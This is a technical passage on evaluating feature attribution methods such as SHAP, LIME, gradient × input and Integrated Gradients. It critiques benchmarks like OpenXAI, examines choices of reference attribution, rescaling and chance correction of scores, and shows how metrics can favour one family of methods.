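For the first diabetes patient in the experiment by Potyka and colleagues, SHAP gives body mass index a score of −0.006, although its coefficient, 2.855, is the second largest. That is roughly what SHAP should return, even though it looks like a mistake next to the coefficient, because the patient's body mass index is slightly below average and lowers the prediction compared with an average value. The correlation between SHAP and the coefficients for this patient is 0.55, and body mass index accounts for about two thirds of the squared rank differences.

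The averages don't support Potyka and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP does not seem to capture the classifier's true behaviour at all. For a model that is linear in its features, such as logistic regression when we explain the log-odds, the exact SHAP values relative to the average input are wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). If we move every feature to the same distance on the other side of its average, all the SHAP values change sign. This reverses their order, so their Spearman correlation with the coefficients changes from ρ to −ρ. If the data are symmetric around the average, these pairs cancel, and even a correct implementation of SHAP has an average correlation of exactly 0. Real data are not symmetric, and the software may have explained probabilities instead of log-odds, but values such as 0.166 and −0.073 are not evidence that SHAP malfunctioned.

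Correlations near zero don't prove that SHAP's values are correct either. SHAP estimates them from samples, and sampling errors would also push the correlation towards zero. Comparing the output with wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) would show whether sampling errors contributed.

The OpenXAI results are more direct evidence that SHAP and gradient × input measure the same thing. The table lists feature agreement on every dataset except Adult Income, sorted by the gradient × input score from highest to lowest.

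| Dataset | LIME | Gradient × input | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.822 | 0.555 | 0.544 | 0.155 |
| Heart disease | 0.971 | 0.472 | 0.475 | 0.168 |
| Criminal justice | 0.999 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.209 |
| HELOC | 0.910 | 0.205 | 0.195 | 0.149 |
| Diabetes | 0.985 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.154 |
| German credit | 0.971 | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.129 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.954 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.197 |

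The scores of SHAP and gradient × input never differ by more than 0.016, even though both range from far above random to below it. This agreement would be expected if SHAP used a baseline of zero for every feature, because the exact Shapley values of the log-odds would then be wᵢxᵢ, and gradient × input is the same vector times p(1 − p).

The signs also suggest a baseline of zero. Agarwal and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, so with that baseline the attribution wᵢxᵢ can't have the opposite sign to wᵢ. On the six datasets listed besides HELOC, the sign agreement of both methods is within 0.001 of their feature agreement, so practically every top feature they shared with the reference also had the right sign. With the average as baseline, SHAP would have reversed the sign of every feature whose value was below average.

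Rescaling probably also explains why the scores vary so much between datasets. If debt ratio has a few enormous values, rescaling puts almost every applicant near 0, but the coefficient measures the effect of moving across the whole range from 0 to 1 and can be large. The gradient then ranks debt ratio near the top, and gradient × input ranks it near the bottom. A few features like this could push agreement below the random level, as happened on Give Me Some Credit. In the synthetic data, the values in each cluster follow a bell curve, so fewer of them should end up near zero, and multiplying by them should change the ranking less.

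The low scores show that these methods can't replace the gradients, but they are no reason for a lender to avoid the methods when explaining why an applicant's score differs from that of a chosen baseline applicant.

### Integrated Gradients without its multiplication

Integrated Gradients also uses a baseline, and on the linear model worked through earlier it gave the same attribution as gradient × input. Its perfect score in OpenXAI is therefore surprising, but a setting listed in the appendix explains it. Agarwal and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with "multiply_by_inputs" set to false, which leaves out the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) and returns only the average gradient along the path.

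For logistic regression, the gradient at every point on the path is a positive multiple of the coefficients, so the average gradient is too. This version therefore scores 1.000 with any baseline. SmoothGrad also scores 1.000, because it averages gradients at noisy copies of the input. The three-way tie at the top of the HELOC table follows from the algebra and would occur for logistic regression on any dataset.

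With the multiplication restored and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives xᵢwᵢ times a positive number, which is proportional to gradient × input. On HELOC, its pairwise agreement would then have been 0.599 instead of 1.000, and its feature agreement would have been 0.205. The version that OpenXAI tested also lacks completeness, the property many people choose Integrated Gradients for. Leaving out the multiplication is legitimate for estimating slopes, but a leaderboard entry labelled "Integrated Gradients" should include a note about the omission.

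The scores also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, the gradient and Integrated Gradients both had a feature agreement of 0.957 and a sign agreement of 0.469 on HELOC, where the latest version has 1.000. The multiplication does not explain the change, because the settings leave it out in both versions.

The value 0.957 was almost certainly a perfect score. HELOC has 23 features, and the area under a curve that stays at 1 from k = 1 to k = 23 is 22, which divided by 23 gives 0.957. On the Adult Income dataset, which has 13 features, the same three methods scored 0.923, or 12/13.

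The sign agreement is harder to justify, because the gradient of logistic regression can't have half its signs wrong. A likely cause is that the gradients were computed for whichever class each input belonged to or was assigned to, while the coefficients always describe one class. With two classes, the gradients of the two probabilities are exact opposites, so the signs would match the coefficients for one class and be reversed for the other. About half the signs matched on HELOC, where the classes are roughly equal in size, and sign agreement was 0.138 on Adult Income, where they are unequal.

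LIME had a sign agreement of 0.929 on HELOC in that version. Agarwal and colleagues reported that it beat the other methods on the two measures that use signs, while gradient-based methods did relatively poorly. They presented this as an example of how a benchmark can show the limitations of existing methods, but if the mismatch of classes caused these results, they show a limitation of the benchmark instead. Scoring the gradient against itself is an easy way to catch such errors, because any score below the maximum shows that something is wrong with the evaluation.

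### The same reference for every input

Rawal and colleagues argue that an evaluation of local explanations should not prefer the same attribution for every input. They call this principle local contextualization, and using the coefficients as the reference violates it. A method that ignored the input and returned the coefficients for every applicant would score perfectly on all six measures.

The gradient of logistic regression varies only in length, which shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, and none of the six measures takes length into account. OpenXAI also doesn't report scores for agreement with the gradient for its neural networks, which it scores only by perturbing the input. Its published agreement scores therefore don't test whether a method adapts to the input.

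The reference is constant only because the model is linear. For example, the gradient of the anomaly detector σ(x²) has opposite signs at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, so a constant attribution would have the wrong sign at one of them.

Potyka and colleagues trained a nonlinear model, a neural network with five hidden layers of eight units, on each of their datasets. They estimated its gradient by central differences and computed the average Spearman correlation between this estimate and the other methods' scores.

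| Dataset | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.256 |
| Banknotes | 0.837 | 0.640 | 0.260 |
| Breast tumours | 0.938 | 0.293 | 0.297 |

The methods rank in nearly the same order as for logistic regression. LIME's score falls most on the banknotes, from 1.000 to 0.837. But with four features, swapping two adjacent features in the ranking lowers the score by 0.2, so this drop amounts to less than one such swap per banknote. With 30 features, the same swap lowers the score by only 0.0004. A drop of 0.05 on the tumours can therefore involve far more reordering than a drop of 0.16 on the banknotes.

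Potyka and colleagues are more careful with these results than with the earlier ones. They say that a low correlation is hard to interpret without an objective ground truth, and that a high one basically shows that a method gives explanations similar to the gradient's. They still favour the gradient, because its meaning is clear and it has no sampling noise. The gradient was also much faster. On the networks, LIME took 40 to 104 times as long, which is hard to justify when the model is differentiable and the aim is to find its slopes.

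The experiment does not show how much the gradients changed from one input to the next. On each dataset the network's accuracy was within four percentage points of logistic regression's, so the networks may have been close to linear over much of the data. If so, the gradients would vary little between inputs, which is a milder form of the constant-reference problem. An evaluator can check for this by averaging the gradient over the training data and scoring that average as the explanation for every test input. If it scores about as well as LIME, a high score is not evidence that LIME adapts to individual inputs.

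### The blame problem and additive terms

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, argues that when an attribution scores badly, the fault may lie with the attribution method or with the model, and most evaluations can't distinguish the two. Suppose an image classifier recognises an indigo bunting, and LIME marks the bird's body as important. If an evaluator deletes the body and the classifier still predicts a bird, the test lowers LIME's score, but the classifier may be responding strangely to a damaged picture.

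Synthetic data have the same problem, because the model may not have learned the rule that generated the labels. Tests that randomise a network's weights and check whether the attributions change have it too, because a partly randomised network may still work. When people try to predict a model's output from an attribution, their misunderstanding of the task can make the attribution look bad. According to Akhavan Rahnama, only a reference extracted from an interpretable model avoids the blame problem, because it comes directly from the model that the attribution is supposed to explain.

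The evaluator computes the exact gradient from the same network that the attribution method explains, so a low score can't mean that the network failed to learn something. But the results for SHAP show that using the gradient as the reference could explain its low scores, even if neither the method nor the model is at fault.

Akhavan Rahnama does see a fault in the coefficients as a reference. Because they are the same for every input, they are a global explanation of the model, and using them to score local explanations is a category mistake. The proposed alternative uses the log-odds, which for logistic regression are a sum:

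log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ.

The reference attribution for feature i is its term in this sum, wᵢxᵢ, which Akhavan Rahnama calls a Model-Intrinsic Additive Score. The argument for it is that it varies from input to input and reflects the input's position relative to the decision boundary. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) proposes the same kind of reference for logistic regression and for naive Bayes, which also adds up one term per feature, and points out that the methods being scored must explain the log-odds too.

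Variation alone is a weak argument, since a random attribution varies too. The additive term is the existing gradient × input method applied to the log-odds, so it also depends on where zero lies. In OpenXAI's rescaled data, zero is the lowest value of each feature, so an applicant with the lowest income would get an income term of 0, even if low income was the main reason for the rejection. If we centred the features on their averages instead, the model could make the same predictions, but the income term would be wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) and could be the largest.

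Additive references do have one clear advantage, which is that they extend to some nonlinear models. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) uses models of the form

F(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

including neural networks built this way, in which a term may also depend on several features jointly. An explainer may group features differently from the model, so the evaluation first matches up their terms and then compares the contributions. These references change with the input in more interesting ways than wᵢxᵢ, but they still differ from slopes. If one term is x², its contribution at x = −0.5 is 0.25 and its slope is −1. The zero point remains arbitrary as well, since adding 5 to f₁ and subtracting 5 from f₂ leaves every prediction unchanged.

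Using the additive terms wᵢxᵢ as the reference instead of the gradient would reverse the OpenXAI ranking. Pairwise agreement and feature agreement are symmetric, so scoring the gradient against gradient × input gives the same result as scoring gradient × input against the gradient. The new scores can therefore be worked out from the published ones. On HELOC, gradient × input would score 1.000 on both measures, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and OpenXAI's version of Integrated Gradients would all drop to 0.599 on pairwise agreement and 0.205 on feature agreement.

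Rahnama's *Evaluating Local Explanations with MIAS* compares explanations with a model's additive terms instead of its slopes. It reports that LIME and a sampling version of SHAP explain linear regression faithfully but fail on logistic regression and naive Bayes. LIME's failure on logistic regression contrasts with its correlations of 0.976 to 1.000 with the coefficients. SHAP's failure can't be explained by a mismatch with slopes, since slopes aren't the reference here. For the log-odds of logistic regression, exact Shapley values with a zero baseline equal the additive terms, so SHAP's discrepancy there must come from a different baseline, a different output or sampling errors.

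To rule out differences in output or baseline as causes of a low score, an evaluator can use the same output and baseline for the reference and the candidate method. For SHAP and the usual form of Integrated Gradients on logistic regression, with log-odds as the output, the reference is wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). A low score against this reference would come from an error in the implementation or the sampling. LIME fitted to feature values, SmoothGrad and other methods that estimate slopes should be scored against the coefficients wᵢ.

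## Putting scores on a fixed scale

A raw score means little unless the reader knows what a useless attribution and a perfect one would score. On HELOC, the home-loan dataset, gradient × input scored 0.599 on pairwise agreement and 0.205 on feature agreement. Most of that difference comes from the measures themselves, because random attributions scored 0.500 and 0.149.

"Normalisation" can mean rescaling the attributions before comparing them or rescaling the scores afterwards. Rescaling the attributions can change which method scores best. Rescaling the scores on a single measure, with the same constants for every input, keeps the methods in the same order and changes only what 0 and 1 stand for.

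### Rescaling attributions before the comparison

There are three common ways to rescale an attribution a:

- *Largest magnitude:* aᵢ / max |aⱼ|
- *Unit length:* aᵢ / ‖a‖
- *Min-max:* (aᵢ − min a) / (max a − min a)

The table applies them to the running example.

| Rescaling | Gradient | Gradient × input | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2, −1) | (0.3, 2, −3) | 0.58 | 3.36 |
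| Largest magnitude | (1, 0.67, −0.33) | (0.1, 0.67, −1) | 0.58 | 1.12 |
| Unit length | (0.80, 0.53, −0.27) | (0.08, 0.55, −0.83) | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Min-max | (1, 0.75, 0) | (0.66, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Absolute values, then min-max | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.63, 1) | 0.24 | 1.42 |

Dividing the scores by a positive number leaves zero where it was, so ranks, signs, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation stay the same. This affects only measures that depend on size, such as Euclidean distance.

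Min-max scaling also subtracts the minimum, which moves the zero point. A feature with no effect would score 0.25 in the rescaled gradient and 0.6 in the rescaled gradient × input, while x₃, which lowers the output, scores 0 in both. No negative numbers remain, so sign agreement becomes meaningless, and the cosine similarity rises from 0.58 to 0.94. Flipping every sign in the gradient gives a cosine similarity of −1 with the original, but min-max scaling raises it to 0.15. Pearson correlation stays at 0.83 because it subtracts the mean anyway.

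*Does Explainability Transfer?* takes absolute values before min-max scaling, so that its metrics measure where the relevance lies and not "arbitrary scale differences". Dividing by the largest magnitude would also have removed those differences. In a large image, the smallest magnitude is usually close to zero, so subtracting it does little harm, and the main information lost is the signs of the scores. With only three tabular features, the subtraction matters a lot, as the last row of the table shows.

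Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, explain why the largest magnitude is a poor divisor. It depends on a single entry, and it tends to grow with the number of entries. For example, the largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of 100,000 is about 4.4. A noisy map at a higher resolution would therefore shrink more, even if its typical pixel had the same value. Binder and colleagues accept this divisor for displaying maps to people, but for measuring distances they divide by the root mean square,

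√((1/n) Σ aᵢ²),

which gives unit length apart from a constant factor of √n. They decided against the standard deviation because it measures distance from the mean. The mean of an attribution has no particular meaning, whereas zero stands for no contribution.

### Cutting a rescaled map at a threshold

Some evaluators compare an attribution map with an outlined region by rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 and keeping only the pixels above a threshold. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested how much the threshold matters, using 500 photographs of skin lesions and a network that recognises melanoma. Aksoy scored the maps against the outline of the lesion rather than a gradient, using intersection over union (the Jaccard index applied to pixels).

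| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI (Integrated Gradients summed over regions) | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME's score is the same at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but its rank rises from fourth to second to first. Two other variants of Integrated Gradients scored below LIME at all three thresholds. Aksoy explains LIME's constant score by its use of whole image regions. If the map contains only two values, every threshold between them selects the same pixels. The other maps have a few very high values and many low ones, so few of their pixels pass a high threshold.

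Aksoy also finds that the threshold can change scores by more than 200 percentage points, but describes this as a change in rankings. For plain Integrated Gradients, Aksoy compares the scores at single thresholds with the area under the curve of scores across thresholds. The area is 33% below the score at 0.3 and 203% above the score at 0.7, a difference of 236 percentage points. The method's rank does not change, as it is last at all three thresholds.

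Aksoy's remedy is this area, computed from 19 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.95. It avoids picking one threshold but has two problems. The area is not divided by the width of the interval, 0.9, so LIME's constant 0.157 becomes 0.141, and this missing division accounts for the entire 10% shortfall reported for LIME. The area also still depends on how the values are spread. Squaring every value in a map keeps the pixels in the same order but pushes many of them below a given threshold. Keeping the same share of pixels from every map, such as the top 10%, avoids this dependence because it uses only the pixels' order.

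### Three rescalings of scores that can mislead

The formula (1 + ρ)/2 moves a correlation from the range −1 to 1 onto the range 0 to 1, but it also moves the chance level from 0 to 0.5. SHAP's average correlation of −0.073 with the coefficients on the banknotes would become 0.46, which looks like moderate agreement instead of none. Pairwise agreement has the same problem, because without ties it equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's correlation.

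Min-max scaling over the methods tested gives the worst method 0 and the best 1:

(s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min).

Here a method's scaled score depends on which other methods are compared. On HELOC, LIME's feature agreement is 0.910, and the gradient and SmoothGrad both have 1.000. If these are the only three methods, LIME's scaled score is 0. Adding SHAP, whose feature agreement is 0.195, raises LIME's scaled score to 0.89.

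Adding a method can reverse the order of two others if the evaluator averages over several measures. Suppose method A scores 0.9 and 0.5 on two measures, and method B scores 0.6 on both.

| Third method's scores | A's average after min-max | B's average after min-max |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 0 and 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

A wins against one third method and loses against the other, though neither A's nor B's raw scores have changed.

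A z-score is (s − m)/d, where s is a method's score and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of all the methods' scores. A z-score of zero means the method is average for its group. Among the six methods on HELOC, LIME's z-score for feature agreement is +0.52. Without SHAP and gradient × input, it falls to −1.73, because the other three remaining methods all score 1.000. Two of those three necessarily match the gradient on logistic regression, so including them raises the average without adding information. With only two methods, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, however small the difference between their raw scores.

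### Correcting for chance

A more stable scale uses fixed points that do not depend on the other methods:

corrected score = (s − c) / (r − c),

where c is the chance level and r is the score of the reference attribution against itself. Chance becomes 0 and the reference becomes 1. The formula also works for distances, where r = 0 and the corrected score is 1 − s/c. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), which explains how networks assign temperature maps to decades, borrows this "skill score" from the evaluation of forecasts.

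The next table applies it to the HELOC scores that Agarwal and colleagues published for logistic regression.

| Measure | Random | LIME, raw | LIME, corrected | Gradient × input, raw | Gradient × input, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.85 | 0.599 | 0.20 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.002 | 0.946 | 0.95 | 0.291 | 0.29 |
| Feature agreement | 0.149 | 0.910 | 0.89 | 0.205 | 0.07 |
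| Rank agreement | 0.046 | 0.682 | 0.67 | 0.029 | −0.02 |
| Sign agreement | 0.076 | 0.910 | 0.90 | 0.205 | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.024 | 0.682 | 0.67 | 0.029 | 0.01 |

SHAP's corrected scores are within 0.02 of those for gradient × input on every measure. The correction matters most for pairwise agreement, where an uncorrected score of 0.599 is only a fifth of the way from chance to the reference. Gradient × input does slightly worse than random numbers on rank agreement, but it beats chance on sign agreement. This is because it has the right sign for practically every top feature it shares with the gradient, while a random attribution has the wrong sign for half of those it shares.

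The corrected scores have the same end points on every metric, but the values in between are not comparable across metrics. For example, the same LIME attributions score 0.67 on rank agreement and 0.95 on Spearman correlation. Averaging the six rows would therefore give a number with no clear meaning.

For some measures, the chance level can be calculated directly. With n features in random order and with random signs, the expected scores are k/n for feature agreement, 1/n for rank agreement, and half those values for the signed versions. Rank agreement on HELOC should therefore be about 1/23 = 0.043 by chance, close to the measured 0.046. Signed cosine similarity, Pearson and Spearman correlations have a chance level of 0 if the random values are centred on zero.

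For measures based on absolute values, the chance level depends on how the entries are distributed. For example, two long, unrelated vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.64 if they contain the absolute values of normally distributed entries. The evaluator can estimate the chance level without assuming a distribution by shuffling the candidate's entries many times and averaging the scores. For gradient × input in the running example, this gives a chance level of −0.07 with signs and 0.78 without them. The raw cosine similarity is 0.58 in both cases, so the corrected score is 0.61 with signs and −0.92 without them.

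### What it means to set the gradient at 1

On an agreement measure, no attribution can score higher than the reference, which here is the exact gradient. Any difference from the gradient lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, even if it makes the attribution describe the model better for the user's purpose.

On Adult Income, another dataset that Agarwal and colleagues used, LIME's corrected pairwise agreement with the gradient is 0.76, well short of the gradient's own score. Agarwal and colleagues also perturbed the features that each attribution ranked highest and recorded the change in the predicted probability. The average change was 0.126 for LIME, 0.124 for the gradient and 0.043 for random numbers, which gives LIME a score of 1.02 by the same formula. LIME's advantage is tiny, and some of the dataset's features are discrete, so a test with larger changes need not favour the exact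 slopes. But a scale based on changes in prediction allows a method to score higher than the gradient.

Saturated networks could produce larger discrepancies. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* splits the path from the baseline to a photograph at the point where the class's logit has completed 90% of its rise. For Inception-v3, this point is on average 28% of the way along. Attributions from the steep part before the split and the flat part after it had a cosine similarity of only 0.26. The researchers then removed pixels in order of attribution, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest, and measured the area between the two output curves. This area, which is larger for better rankings, was 0.284 for the steep part and 0.157 for the flat part.

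The photograph is at the end of the flat part, so its exact gradient would probably agree poorly with the attribution from the steep part. Scoring against that gradient would then penalise the attribution that better identified which pixels to remove, which is fair only if users care about small changes to the photograph. For a chart axis, a label such as "agreement with the gradient (1 = identical)" is therefore safer than "faithfulness".

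### Negative scores and small denominators

Clipping negative corrected scores to 0 would make strongly negative scores look like noise. An attribution with every sign reversed, for example, gets a signed Spearman correlation of −1, and the likely cause is a simple error, such as explaining the wrong class.

A negative score can also mean that the test is poorly matched to the method. In *Finding the right XAI method*, the gradient, SmoothGrad and two related methods got negative scores on one faithfulness metric. The metric replaced pixels with a fixed value and compared the change in output with the sum of those pixels' attributions. Slopes do not predict this change, because it also depends on how far each pixel's value moves. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) also keeps negative values in its summary score, which subtracts area wherever an attribution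 does worse than a random one.

Clipping each input's score at 0 before averaging also biases the average, because it gives random rankings a positive score. With 23 features, the Spearman correlations of random rankings average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Setting the negative ones to 0 raises the average to about 0.09, which is higher than the corrected feature agreement score for gradient × input.

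The formula becomes unstable when r is close to c. For feature agreement on a dataset with seven features and k = 5, chance agreement is 0.71. An attribution that shares four of the top five features gets a corrected score of 0.3, and one that shares three gets −0.4. At k = 7 every attribution scores 1, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Perturbation scores can have small gaps too. When Agarwal and colleagues perturbed the features that each attribution ranked lowest on HELOC, the average change in probability (lower is better) was 0.098 for random numbers, 0.096 for SHAP and 0.073 for the gradient. These averages give SHAP a corrected score of 0.08, but because they are rounded to three decimals, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.12. For a single input the gap may be close to zero, which can produce a ratio such as 50 or −50 that dominates an average. It is safer to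 average s, c and r over the inputs first and then compute one ratio.

Another solution is to avoid ratios. Gevaert and colleagues generate one random map for each image and use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not assume normally distributed scores, to check whether a method scores better than the random maps. If it does, they report the median difference in score. A difference has no denominator that could become zero, but it stays in the units of the measure.

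### Why raw perturbation scores differ between models

Agreement with a reference has a known maximum. For many perturbation scores, the maximum depends on the model and the input. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, study a widely used one, the area over the perturbation curve. The evaluator removes features one at a time in the order given by an attribution and averages the drop in output:

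AOPC = (1/n) Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x without the first i features in the order)].

Removing the most important features first gives a score called comprehensiveness, for which higher is better. Removing the least important features first gives sufficiency, for which lower is better.

Edin and colleagues use four small models whose features are all 1 at the input and become 0 when removed. Every model outputs 1 at the input:

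- f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
- f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄
- f₃ = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)
- f₄ = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

For f₁, the best order gives drops of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the cumulative drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. The best order for f₂ averages 0.90. Both orders are perfect, but f₂ scores higher because it relies on fewer features. Interactions between features also affect the score, because removing one feature from an "and" pair has an immediate effect, while removing one from an "or" pair has none. A raw score of 0.65 is therefore the worst possible result for f₄ but higher than any order can achieve for f₃.

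The normalised version rescales each score by the limits for that model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC).

To find the exact limits, Edin and colleagues try every order. With 12 words there are 479 million orders, although only 4,096 different sets of words to remove, so storing the model's outputs would save most of the work. For longer texts they use beam search:

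1. Start with an empty order and add each feature in turn as the first to be removed.
2. Keep the B partial orders with the highest total drop.
3. Extend each of them by every remaining feature, and again keep the best B.
4. Continue until the orders are complete, then repeat the whole search for the lowest total.

This takes about Bn² model evaluations for each limit. To choose B, Edin and colleagues double it until the limits stop changing. A beam of 5 was enough for four of their five text datasets, but the news dataset needed 1,000, possibly because several words had to be removed together before the output changed. With a beam of 5, a text of 100 words or word pieces took about a minute on a data-centre GPU, and one of 512 took about ten minutes. Since beam search can miss the best or worst order, the limits it finds may be too narrow, and a normalised score can then fall outside 0 to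 1.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) turn the same kind of search into an attribution method, with the best removal order as the explanation. Such a method would, by construction, score close to 1 on this scale.

Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods. On short restaurant and business reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be close to the limit for the first and far below it for the second. They then used Kendall's correlation to compare the rankings before and after normalisation.

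| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News articles | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

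Normalisation often reordered the models, which casts doubt on the eleven studies Edin and colleagues found that compare raw scores across models. The rankings of attribution methods within one model changed much less, and Edin and colleagues consider normalisation unnecessary for those. Normalisation leaves the order unchanged for a single input, where all the methods share the same limits, but it can change the order over many inputs because dividing by a narrow range gives an input more weight in the average. The correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 suggest that this happened on some datasets.

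A zero on this scale is the worst possible order, not a random one. Working out the average over all orders for the four small models shows how much this matters:

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Random order, raw | Random order, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| f₂ | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| f₃ | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.417 | 0.33 |
| f₄ | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.833 | 0.67 |

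A normalised score of 0.6 is well above chance for f₃ but below chance for f₄. Anyone comparing models should therefore also report the normalised score of a random order, or use that score as the scale's zero.

### When chance differs from one input to the next

In tabular data, every input has the same number of features and the same chance level, but in images with outlined objects, the chance level rises with the size of the object. Aksoy found that Grad-CAM's score rose from 0.046 on small skin lesions to 0.171 on large ones, but random maps would also show some of this increase. A random fifth of the pixels has an expected overlap of about 0.05 with a lesion covering 7% of the picture and about 0.09 with one covering 14%.

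*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) corrects scores for chance separately for each image. Jaheen tested whether attribution maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. Jaheen trained three types of network to tell malignant from benign lesions, then scored maps from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion against radiologists' outlines on 1,345 images with cancer.

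One score is the percentage of maps whose highest point lies within 5 mm of the lesion. Its chance level is the area of the lesion plus this 5 mm margin, divided by the area of the breast. Grad-CAM hit 44% of the targets in dense breasts and 58% in non-dense breasts. Different chance levels cannot explain the gap, because a random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts.

The other score, the energy lift, compares the average attribution per pixel inside and outside the lesion:

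lift = log₂ [(E/π) / ((1 − E)/(1 − π))],

where E is the lesion's share of the total positive attribution and π is its share of the breast's area. A uniform map scores 0 for a lesion of any size, and each additional point, or bit, doubles the ratio. If the lesion received no attribution, the logarithm would be minus infinity, so Jaheen first mixes in 1% of a uniform map by replacing E with (E + 0.01π)/1.01. This sets a floor of about −6.7 bits.

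The lift fixes chance at 0, but its maximum depends on the size of the lesion. A map with all its attribution inside the lesion would score about 13.3 bits if the lesion covered 1% of the breast, and 10.0 bits if it covered 10%. Jaheen therefore also uses a regression to adjust for lesion size, lesion type and other differences between the images.

| Method | Gap in lift before adjustment (bits) | Gap in lift after adjustment (bits) |
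|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 |

A negative gap means worse maps in dense breasts. Most of the change came from the type of lesion. Calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks) scored 1.81 bits lower than solid masses and were more common in dense breasts. Only occlusion kept a statistically significant gap, and that result depended on assuming that lesion type and the other factors affect all three methods equally. When Jaheen let these effects differ between methods, the gaps were −0.17, −0.19 and −0.24 bits, and none was significant.

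## How an evaluation can favour one family of methods

An evaluator who puts the gradient at 1 guarantees it first place, and methods that smooth or estimate it, such as SmoothGrad and LIME fitted to feature values, usually come next. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that anyone can arrange this for any method. Let d(x) be the favoured method's attribution at x, and score every attribution a by

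m(x, a) = −‖a − d(x)‖.

The highest possible score is 0, and the favoured method always gets it. Using this metric amounts to declaring that method the best, which Zhou and Shah call "seemingly unjustifiable circular logic".

A metric can also be turned into an attribution method. If the metric needs only the model, the input and the attribution, the new method is to search for the attribution with the highest score. So even a metric with no reference attribution favours some method, although working out which one may take some algebra.

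### Swapping the reference

The running example, f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ at (0.1, 1, 3), has three candidate references: the gradient, the exact Shapley values with a baseline of zero, and the exact Shapley values with the average input (0, 1, 1) as the baseline. The table gives the cosine similarity between each attribution and each reference.

| Attribution | Reference: gradient | Reference: Shapley, zero baseline | Reference: Shapley, average baseline |
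|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, −1): gradient, SmoothGrad | 1 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| (0.3, 2, −3): gradient × input, Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.58 | 1 | 0.83 |
| (0.3, 0, −2): SHAP with average baseline | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1 |

All three attributions are computed correctly, and each comes first against one reference.

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduces XAI-Bench, a library that generates data from known distributions so that exact Shapley values can be computed. One of its metrics is the Pearson correlation between a method's attributions and those values. For a neural network trained on correlated features, SHAP scored 0.810 and LIME 0.711, whereas OpenXAI had LIME far ahead of SHAP. One would expect SHAP to do better against this reference because it estimates Shapley values, but the two benchmarks also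 differ in their data, models and settings for LIME, so the reference may not explain the whole reversal.

SHAPR, a variant of SHAP for dependent features, scored highest, at 0.930. The reference in this experiment fills in absent features with values that are likely given the present ones. SHAPR does the same, while SHAP treats the features as independent. Liu and colleagues also implement a reference that assumes independence, which would presumably favour SHAP.

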